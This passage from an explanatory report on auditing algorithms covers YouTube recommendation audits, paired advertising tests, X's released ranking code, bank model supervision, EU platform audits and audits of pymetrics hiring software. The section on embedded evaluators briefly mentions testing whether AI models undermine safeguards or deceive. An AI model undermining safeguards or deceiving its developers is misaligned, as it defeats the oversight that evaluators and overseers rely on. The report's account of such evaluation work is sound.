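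Replacing the seed, a single video, changed the average popularity of the recommended videos by 1.5 to 2.9 million views, while replacing all 32 training videos changed it by only 0.8 to 1.8 million. Average views also fell from 13.7 million at the first step to 6.0 million at the tenth, so an auditor who stopped early could conclude that YouTube promotes popular videos, while one who continued could conclude that it leads people towards less popular ones.

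Other choices made no statistically significant difference, such as watching a tenth of each training video instead of a quarter, or using browser cookies instead of a logged-in account. But Chandio and colleagues compared only four sets of recommendations per version, so they could have missed a modest effect. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, however, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) found that being logged in affected how closely recommendations matched an account's history.

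Chandio and colleagues did not measure political slant, so their experiment can't settle the dispute about extremes. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) addressed that dispute in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They trained 100,000 simulated users, each on 100 videos from one of five political positions, from very left to very right. The top homepage recommendation was very right for 65.5 per cent of the very-right users and very left for 58.0 per cent of the very-left ones.

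The accounts then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. The very-right videos watched by very-right accounts became only slightly more extreme, from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. However, a growing share of recommendations came from channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. The share never exceeded 2.5 per cent, yet up to 40 per cent of very-right accounts encountered such a channel. These figures are compatible because a 2.5 per cent chance at each of 20 steps gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one encounter (1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40).

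Another audit, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used 360 simulated users and found the left-leaning slant its title describes, while Haroon and colleagues found the strongest effects among right-leaning accounts. Chandio and colleagues note that the two audits differed in how they maintained accounts, how long they watched videos and which seeds they chose. Based on Chandio and colleagues' own results, the choice of seeds is the most likely of these explanations for the different findings, though the audits may also have measured slant differently.

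Neither audit could show whether YouTube made anyone's viewing more partisan, because neither compared its accounts with what the same person would have watched without following the recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues built this comparison from the browsing records of a US panel. They selected 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos. One account then watched the real person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed simple rules:

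- Watch the "up next" video.
- Watch a random video from the sidebar.
- Watch a random video from the homepage.

The researchers defined a user's preference as

preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following account's videos.

A positive result means the person watched videos that were more partisan than those they would have seen by following the recommendations. The estimates, adjusted for the first 60 videos, were 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation between videos was 0.08. The gap was largest for people who had watched the most far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, moderated what people watched.

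This conclusion can be true even if partisan users get mostly partisan recommendations. Suppose 8 of every 10 videos a committed partisan chooses are partisan. YouTube recommends 5 partisan videos out of every 10 to this user and 1 out of every 10 to a new user. An auditor who compares the two users' recommendations finds that YouTube gives partisans more partisan content, 5 videos against 1. An auditor who compares the partisan's recommendations with their own choices finds that YouTube moderates their viewing, 5 videos against 8. The auditors disagree only if both claim to have measured "the effect of the algorithm" without saying what they compared it with.

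However, YouTube's recommendations had probably led people to some of the videos in their real viewing histories, and the method counts those videos as the person's own preference. The accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so the experiment might miss slower effects. It is good evidence that following recommendations in early 2023 did not generally push far-right viewers further right, but much weaker evidence about how they started watching far-right videos, especially if they did so before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

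### Paired advertisements

Advertising is also hard to audit from outside, because the advertiser, the platform and rival advertisers all influence who sees an advertisement. Suppose an employer asks a platform to show a job advertisement to equal numbers of men and women, and 60 per cent of the people who see it are men. The platform's software may have favoured men, but more men may also have been online, or other advertisers may have outbid the employer for women's attention.

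Auditors can separate these explanations by running two advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. If 60 per cent of the people who see one advertisement are men, compared with 45 per cent for the other, the number of men online can't explain the 15-point gap, because it affects both advertisements. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) used this approach on Facebook in *Discrimination through Optimization*. Their advertisements for lumber jobs went mostly to men and those for supermarket cashier jobs mostly to women, although the researchers had requested the same audience for both.

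Facebook might have been learning from users' reactions, for instance if more men clicked on the lumber advertisements. To test this, Ali and colleagues made some images almost transparent, so that people could not see them but software could. Facebook still delivered the advertisements to different audiences, which suggests it was using the images themselves to predict who would be interested.

A platform could still argue that lumber and cashier jobs need different skills, and that it was showing the advertisements to qualified people. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) addressed this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by pairing jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces had different shares of men and women. One pair consisted of advertisements for delivery work at Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and at Instacart, which had more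 women. On Facebook, the audience for the Domino's advertisement had a larger share of men than the audience for the Instacart one, but the researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn.

Qualifications don't explain the gap on Facebook well, because the two jobs required similar ones. But the test can't show which information Facebook's software relied on, and the LinkedIn result applies only to the jobs tested. Auditors also have to choose pairs of jobs with similar requirements. If one delivery job required a car and the other allowed bicycles, that difference could explain a gap.

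### What X's published code left out

Source code could in principle show why a feed behaves as it does. X has published much of its recommendation code since 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who had also tested the Instagram and TikTok interfaces, audited the September 2025 version. Because that version has about 615,000 lines, they started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code, model or data behind it.

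They also checked whether the feed still used each piece of code. They found that 36 references to settings missing from the release were in old code that the 2025 feed no longer used. Without this check, they could have reported on mechanisms that X had already abandoned.

The code shows the main steps in assembling X's For You feed. The system collects about 1,700 posts, removes any older than 48 hours and sends the rest to a model that predicts how likely the user is to react in each of 15 ways, such as liking or replying. It then multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

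base score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*p*₁₅.

Further adjustments then change the score. With the default settings, for example, a reply by someone the user doesn't follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, of its score.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the code depended on something that X had not released. These included the prediction model and the values of the 30 ranking weights, which are all zero by default. Weights of zero would give every post the same base score, so X presumably uses other values when the system is running.

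Those values could reverse the order of a feed. Suppose a user has a 30 per cent chance of liking post A and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, compared with 10 and 2 per cent for post B. If likes and replies have equal weight, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.12. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as in documentation from 2023, A scores 0.57 and B scores 0.64. An auditor who has the formula but not the weights can't tell which post would come first.

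The audit also did not establish how much reach users gain by paying for a blue checkmark. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts by users with the checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer applies these multipliers, but its prediction model still receives the author's checkmark status. Because the model is missing, nobody outside X can tell from the code whether the checkmark raises a post's score or by how much.

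Grok, X's language model, can label posts as spam, violent, gory or adult, and filters can then remove them. The release also omits X's instructions to Grok and the definitions of these labels. The filters are off by default, and the release does not show whether X has turned them on. Grok also labels posts as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for statistics, and no ranking code in the release uses it. The label is therefore an unlikely cause of the right-leaning amplification that Morosini and colleagues found in 2024, but many other causes remain possible because the release lacks models and settings.

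Even a complete release would not prove how the live feed works. X can change settings while the system runs and vary them between users, and outsiders can't confirm that the published code is the code in use. Elon Musk said in March 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but this public version had received only two substantial updates by the time of the audit. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the rewritten version that X published separately in January 2026.

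The code does help auditors ask for the right evidence. To find out how much a checkmark affects ranking, for example, they could ask X to score the same posts with and without one. With this paired test inside the platform, they wouldn't have to infer the effect from thousands of simulated users' feeds.

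## The case for continuing supervision

A supervisory examination is a recurring inspection by an authority with the legal power to demand information and order changes. X can ignore a researcher who asks it to score the same posts with and without a checkmark, but such an authority can require an answer and repeat the test after the next update.

A hiring tool that passed an audit in January may have a new model by March, and the employer may have started using the tool for warehouse jobs as well as office jobs. A supervisor who returns can catch such changes and check whether the vendor made the fixes it promised. Because the supervisor sees many firms, it might also notice that one vendor's tool rejects twice as many older applicants as competitors' tools do for similar jobs, which it couldn't learn from that vendor's records alone. Vendors also have more reason to act on a finding if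 ignoring it could lead to a fine.

### Systems that change after the audit

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-3.5 improved at this task over the same period, so a customer could not have assumed that an update would improve or worsen performance.

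Newer evidence comes from hiring, where GPT-3.5 and some later models favoured opposite racial groups in paired tests by Gao and colleagues. These were separate models, not silent updates to one, but an employer whose vendor switches between them may notice only a new version number. X also removed the explicit bonus for paying users from its ranking formula between its 2023 and 2025 code releases.

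New versions may also arrive more often. The nonprofit evaluator METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

An employer can avoid some of this by keeping one version of a model fixed, but the applicants will still change. Suppose hiring software advances 60 per cent of experienced applicants and 20 per cent of inexperienced ones, whatever their sex. If half the men and half the women have experience, it advances 40 per cent of each and the impact ratio is 1.0. The employer then starts recruiting at a college where most students are women, and the share of women applicants with experience drops to a quarter. The same model now advances 30 per cent of women, and the impact ratio falls to 0.75.

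### How examiners check a bank's models

US banks use models to approve loans, set credit limits and detect fraud, and examiners have inspected those models for decades. The best-known guidance is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it in 2026, but it is still the clearest description of how an examination cycle works.

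The bank starts the cycle by listing every model it uses, is developing or has recently retired. It then ranks them by how complex they are and how much depends on them. A model that approves credit cards would rank above one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch. If the bank leaves a model off the list, nobody is likely to check it later.

Next, the bank validates its important models. SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understood the model, had no stake in it and had enough influence to get it changed. Validators examine each model's theory and data, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose the credit card model predicted that 300 of 10,000 customers would default and 360 did. If customers default independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, so 360 defaults is about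 3.5 standard deviations above the prediction. The model probably underestimates risk, but defaults may not have been independent. A recession could have hit many customers at once, so the validators need to look at the economy before they blame the model.

The examiners ask for the inventory, the validation reports and the records of earlier problems. They study a few high-risk models closely, interview the people who built and validated them, and may ask the bank to rerun a model with different assumptions. Mostly they judge the bank's validation rather than repeating it, much as a criterion auditor judges a vendor's own tests. Unlike the vendor, the bank can't choose which documents to hand over.

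If the validators had noticed the extra defaults and the bank had done nothing, the examiners would write this up as a finding, with its cause and the correction they require. The OCC calls its more serious findings "matters requiring attention". The bank's board commits to a plan with deadlines, and if the bank misses them, the agency can issue a formal order or a fine. At a later examination, the examiners test whether the correction works. A new monitoring policy would not close the finding if the model still predicted too few defaults.

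### What replaced SR 11-7

The agencies issued the replacement on 17 April 2026. It covers many of the same topics, including validation, monitoring, governance and vendor models. But the OCC bulletin announcing it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards" and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The OCC also withdrew the booklet its examiners used for model risk and its 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

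SR 11-7 was never a law, but Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers relied on it heavily. Examiners can still act when a bank breaks the law or runs itself unsafely. But without SR 11-7, they have lost the shared description of good practice that let them object to a weak model before it did any damage.

The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that summarises loan applications. An opinion article in American Banker complained that this leaves banks to sort out many of the risks of AI for themselves. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. For now, the exclusion limits how far bank supervision can serve as a precedent for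 supervising AI.

### False alarms from monthly checks

Frequent checks catch more faults. The significance test described earlier, on 100 men and 100 women, misses a real gap between rates of 50 and 40 per cent about seven times in ten. If a supervisor repeats the test every month for a year on new applicants, the chance of missing the gap in all twelve tests is 0.7¹², or about 1 per cent.

The same repetition multiplies false alarms. If the software treats everyone alike and each check has a 5 per cent error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

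1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46,

provided the checks are independent. A supervisor watching 50 even-handed tools in this way should expect about 30 false alarms a year (50 × 12 × 0.05). If each check reuses the earlier months' data, the checks are not independent and the risk grows more slowly, but ten looks at accumulating data still carry about a 19 per cent chance of a false alarm.

The supervisor could wait until December and run one test on the whole year's 1,200 men and 1,200 women. This would almost certainly find the gap and would keep the error rate at 5 per cent, but women would by then have been at a disadvantage for twelve months. The supervisor could instead divide the 5 per cent among the twelve monthly checks and report a fault only when a result is significant at 0.42 per cent. This keeps the overall error rate within 5 per cent whether or not the checks are independent, but it makes each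 check less sensitive.

Sequential tests let the supervisor look at any time and still control the error. Suppose the supervisor wants to detect a bias like the one in the earlier example of matched CVs, where 60 of the 100 split pairs favoured the white-sounding name. The supervisor keeps a score,

S = 1.2ᵃ × 0.8ᵇ,

where *a* is the number of split pairs favouring the white-sounding name and *b* the number favouring the other. The multipliers are the probability of each result if the bias exists, 0.6 or 0.4, divided by 0.5, its probability if the tool is fair. For a fair tool, the average multiplier is ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score, starting at 1, has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The supervisor can therefore raise an alarm at 20 and keep the error rate at or below 5 per cent, however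 many times it looks.

After 60 split pairs have gone one way and 40 the other, the score is about 7.5, which is not yet high enough to raise an alarm. If the next 50 split pairs continue in the same proportion, the score reaches 20.5. The supervisor could also run a second score for bias in the other direction and raise both thresholds to 40.

This test is poor at catching a fault that appears late. If the tool is fair for a year and produces 1,200 evenly divided split pairs, the score falls to 0.96⁶⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 billion. If the vendor then installs a biased model, the score takes nearly 14 months to reach 20.

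The CUSUM method, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With resets, even a fair tool will eventually set off an alarm, so the supervisor has to decide how often it can tolerate a false one. With a threshold of 12,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 12,000 split pairs, or ten years at 100 a month. A change to 60–40 results would take about five months to detect. To detect it sooner, the supervisor would need more pairs each month or would have to accept more frequent false alarms.

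### Yearly audits and enforcement in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) combines independent audits with a supervisor. Each online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor's conclusion on each legal duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Google explains in its follow-up report that any conclusion other than "positive" should come with recommendations and, where applicable, a timeframe. The platform must then publish what it has done about the recommendations, or justify not acting on them.

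The European Commission can demand a company's data and internal documents, inspect its premises and require it to explain its algorithms, all without waiting for the auditor. It can also fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Nineteen services published audits in the first round in late 2024. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. The second round, a year later, covered 23 services, and 21 had published their audits by early December 2025. Of those 21 services, 19 received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one.

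One failed duty is enough to make a whole audit negative, so these results can look poor even when platforms meet most of their duties. KPMG (2026), which audits some of these platforms itself, calculated that only 11 per cent of conclusions on individual duties were negative in the first round and 6 per cent in the second. If a platform had 50 duties and a 6 per cent chance of failing each one independently, it would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one. Duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions in the second round.

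The fall from 11 to 6 per cent is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. The shares of positive, qualified and negative conclusions add up to 100 per cent, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor declined to give a conclusion. If an auditor stops giving conclusions on duties that a platform used to fail, these figures can improve even though the platform has changed nothing.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes two rounds of audits at X. Although the European Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on how the company assessed and reduced risks to society, such as harm to public debate. X had told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but never produced it. Citing the investigation, X declined to carry out FTI's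 recommendations on assessing and reducing risks, and it hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Those three firms carried out 17 of the 19 first-round audits. Under the same guidance, auditors had already withheld conclusions on risk duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The group reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

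Where the three large firms did give opinions on these duties, they mostly checked whether the platform had documented a process. FTI was the only auditor to find a failure. This doesn't prove that FTI was stricter, because X may have had worse records than other platforms. But the two rounds at X show that the choice of auditor affected whether the public got an opinion at all. Another source of variation is that some platforms set the benchmarks for their own compliance, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

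On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued its first DSA fine, of €120 million, against X for misleading users with its verification badge and for poor transparency about advertising. Neither Albert nor Compact reports how X's auditors had judged its compliance with those duties, and neither describes any case in which the Commission found a breach after an auditor had found compliance. Such a case may never appear if auditors keep withholding conclusions during investigations, because there would be no audit opinion to compare with the Commission's finding.

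The Commission fined X two years after opening its investigation, and when Albert wrote later that month, the Commission had still not decided whether X's handling of risks to society broke the law. A company that retrains a model every week would have gone through about a hundred versions in those two years. TikTok avoided a fine by negotiating binding commitments on advertising transparency, including a public archive of its advertisements.

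### Evaluators inside AI companies

Companies that build the most advanced AI models now let some outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that an evaluator with access like an employee's can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about releasing it and talk to the staff involved. A tester who receives only the finished model would not learn, for example, that managers had overruled a warning a month earlier.

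In October 2026, Anthropic began giving this kind of access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements differ considerably. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the one at Anthropic, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of those at OpenAI.

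| Evaluator | Team or length | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, with company equipment and workspace | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine safeguards in training, testing or internal use | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
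| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception, using a handful of models | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

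*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's explanation that it also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need logs or OpenAI's confirmation before it could report this. Apollo could at least disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

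Unlike supervisors such as bank examiners and the European Commission, these evaluators cannot compel evidence or order corrections. Their access depends on agreements with the companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not change this. It calls for companies to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. However, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

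*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and control over the pace of development. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) gives more detail. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started developing a model or tried to use one internally. A federal agency or government-licensed organisation would act as external auditor and simulate cyberattacks to test whether a thief could steal the model. The government would block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities.

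The power to stop a product over a bad finding would turn the audit into supervision. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's outline is only a request to Congress, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception outside the company as chilly. California and New York already regulate frontier developers, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents regular risk reports and independent evaluation as additions to what those states' laws require. The EU has gone further, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which allow it to demand information and conduct its own evaluations.

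### Capture, expertise, secrecy and cost

Supervisors who spend years with a firm may come to share its staff's point of view, which economists call capture. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. His interviewees described examiners who deferred to the banks, and one reported seeing capture happen within weeks. Embedded evaluators face a similar pressure, because they work alongside the company's staff and need the company's goodwill to be invited back.

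Supporters of supervision propose rotating examiners between firms and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have examined. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include a section on such cooling-off periods. Publishing findings also helps because outsiders can then ask why a supervisor let a fault persist.

Even a supervisor who finds the right faults can fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had changed an assumption in its model of interest-rate risk in April 2022, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. Supervisors criticised the bank's modelling that November. Continuing supervision gave them the chance to notice the change and follow it up, but they were too slow to insist on a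 remedy.

Expertise is also scarce. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for estimating possible losses at one of its investment offices, which halved the estimate from $132 million to $66 million. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had told the OCC to expect the fall and that the OCC had not questioned it. The office later lost more than $6 billion. The OCC didn't need advanced mathematics to ask why the estimate had halved while the investments stayed the same, so some of what looks like a shortage of expertise is a shortage of attention. Evaluating AI models does require specialists, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Unless governments pay comparable salaries, most of those specialists will work for the companies or their contractors.

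US bank examiners must also keep their findings confidential. The public learned about Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings only after the bank had failed. Defenders of this secrecy say that banks are franker with examiners in private, and that publishing a weakness could cause depositors to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. The second argument is weak for hiring software, where a bad report would probably lead employers to stop buying the product. Security flaws are a better reason for secrecy, because attackers could use them. Transluce's agreement is a compromise in which the public gets a redacted report and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full one.

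One objection to continuing supervision is its cost. The OCC has had to reassure small banks that its guidance did not require them to validate every model each year, and it expects the 2026 version to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The usual reply is that supervisors can concentrate on the largest risks, which the ranking of models in a bank's inventory is meant to help them do. A regulator of hiring software could collect monthly selection rates from every vendor, run a sequential test on them, and send examiners only to vendors whose scores crossed the threshold. It would still need to visit some vendors at random, because a vendor that discarded applications before counting them would report good figures every month.

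## Whether a second audit would reach the same finding

Two audits of the same software may disagree because one auditor made a mistake, or because the auditors asked different questions or used different data. Audits of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games, show how hard it can be to tell which. Academic auditors passed the company's software in 2020, and the company's own researchers reported similar results for Black and white applicants. In 2026, another academic team found dozens of jobs for which the software had recommended Black applicants much less often than the most successful group.

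### What the 2020 audit checked

To build a model for a job, pymetrics asked at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role to play 12 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. The software learned how their play differed from that of other people in pymetrics' database, then scored applicants by how closely they resembled the staff.

Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had disclosed their sex and race. The company promised to release the model only if every impact ratio in this group was at least 0.8. It checked two cutoffs, which passed the top 50 per cent and the top 30 per cent of scores.

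Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, investigated whether the company kept this promise. They asked five questions:

- Did the code calculate the ratios correctly for both sexes and five racial or ethnic groups?
- Did the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could an employer get a biased model through the test by supplying manipulated data?
- Could a careless or malicious pymetrics employee release a biased model?
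- Did the way the company prepared its data make the test misleading?

The auditors of pymetrics called their work a cooperative audit because the company let outsiders examine its private code. The company paid for the audit through a research contract with Northeastern University, whose *Algorithm Audits* page publishes the contract and budget. The auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings. They could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems, and they did not tell the company in advance which tests they would run.

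The auditors saw the working files for seven completed models but the underlying data for only one, so they mostly tested that one. They found no errors in the ratio calculations and confirmed that the models did not use race or sex. They then acted as a dishonest employer might, for example by inventing staff data with too many white men. Each time, the software either failed to produce a model that passed the test or produced one that passed despite the bad data.

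Nothing in the code stopped an employee from skipping the test. But pymetrics made its data scientists complete a checklist of more than 100 questions for each model and had a second data scientist review it. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard.

Finally, the auditors checked how pymetrics handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, so this could have made them look more like other players than they were. The auditors repeated the fairness test with six other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still passed at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile.

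The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, with several qualifications. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predicted job performance, or how the company rechecked its models on real applicants after release.

The pass is good evidence that the standard code ran the promised test, but weaker evidence about results for the people who later applied for any particular job. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues warned in the version of *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* published in 2021, which has four pymetrics employees as co-authors, that the reference group might not resemble future applicants. The company also used that group to choose between candidate models. If it tried many, the chosen model might have done well partly by luck, and its ratios could be lower among new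 people.

### From an average to individual positions

The company's own researchers analysed 60 models that 26 employers had used to screen about 400,000 real applicants, and calculated an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black applicants compared with white applicants. The ratios varied between models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they were normally distributed, about one model in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8, which is 1.3 standard deviations below the average. Some of those low ratios could have been due to chance, but a reader who saw only the average would not have known about them.

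In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained a much larger set of records from pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. They first pooled all the applications from people who had given their race. The software had recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

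They then analysed each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact on a group if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. They had enough data to do this for Black applicants at 772 positions, and found adverse impact at 82 (10.6 per cent). Those 82 positions received 25.9 per cent of all Black applicants' applications. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

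**Correcting for many tests.** Before a correction for multiple testing, the count was 136 positions, or 17.6 per cent. An auditor who tests 772 even-handed positions at the 5 per cent level should expect about 39 significant differences by chance (772 × 0.05). Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to limit these false alarms. It ranks the *m* results by their p-values, starting with the smallest, and finds the largest *k* for which

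*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × *k* ÷ *m*.

The first *k* results then count as significant. With 772 tests, the tenth-smallest p-value would have to be about 0.00065 or less to meet this condition. The method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5 per cent, which would be about four of the 82 positions.

The corrected figure is better for describing the vendor as a whole. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate, since an investigation can rule out a false alarm. Neither figure shows that the remaining positions have no gap, because some may have had too few applicants for the test to detect one.

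Only about 40 per cent of applicants had given their race. In 2020, pymetrics had told its auditors that more than 75 per cent of players completed its demographic survey. Both figures could be right, because some employers did not let the company collect this information. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the number of affected positions and applicants, because they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race. The effect on the percentages is harder to predict. For example, if people who expected discrimination were less likely to answer, the recorded rates might not represent everyone who applied.

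The applicants also came from around the world, most often from London. The four-fifths rule and the racial categories are American, so the study does not establish how many of the 82 positions could have led to a claim under US law. Even for US jobs, an employer could defend a low ratio by showing that the games measured something the job required. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance.

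### How pooling can hide a gap or create one

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two positions, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Position B | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Both positions | 90 of 200 (45%) | 92 of 200 (46%) | 0.98 |

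The software disadvantages Black applicants at position A and white applicants at position B. Both gaps are statistically significant, but they almost cancel out in the pooled rates. A high recommendation rate for one job does not help Black applicants for another. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article by the same research team, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

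Pooling can also cause a false alarm. Suppose the software selects 20 per cent of applicants for position C and 60 per cent for position D, regardless of race. If 150 Black applicants apply for C and 50 for D, it selects 30 + 30 = 60 of the 200, or 30 per cent. If 50 white applicants apply for C and 150 for D, it selects 10 + 90 = 100, or 50 per cent. The pooled ratio is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, even though the software selects Black and white applicants at the same rate for each position.

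An auditor could avoid this false alarm by calculating the gap within each position and averaging the results. But the average for positions A and B would be only 1 percentage point, which would hide their opposite gaps. To reveal them, the auditor would have to publish the ratio for each position, or at least say how many were low.

Splitting the data makes the ratios noisier because each group is smaller. A position may combine several offices or countries, and an auditor who separated them all might have too few applicants in each to draw any conclusion.

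### Why the pymetrics results are compatible

| Analysis | People studied | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative audit | Earlier players in a reference group | Does the standard code apply the four-fifths rule before release? | Yes |
| Company's own study | Applicants screened by 60 models | How do Black and white applicants compare on average across the models? | Ratio of 0.93 |
| Bommasani and colleagues, pooled | All applicants who gave their race | How do Black and white applicants compare overall? | Ratio of 0.90 |
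| Bommasani and colleagues, by position | Applicants for each of 772 positions | How many positions had adverse impact on Black applicants? | 82 |

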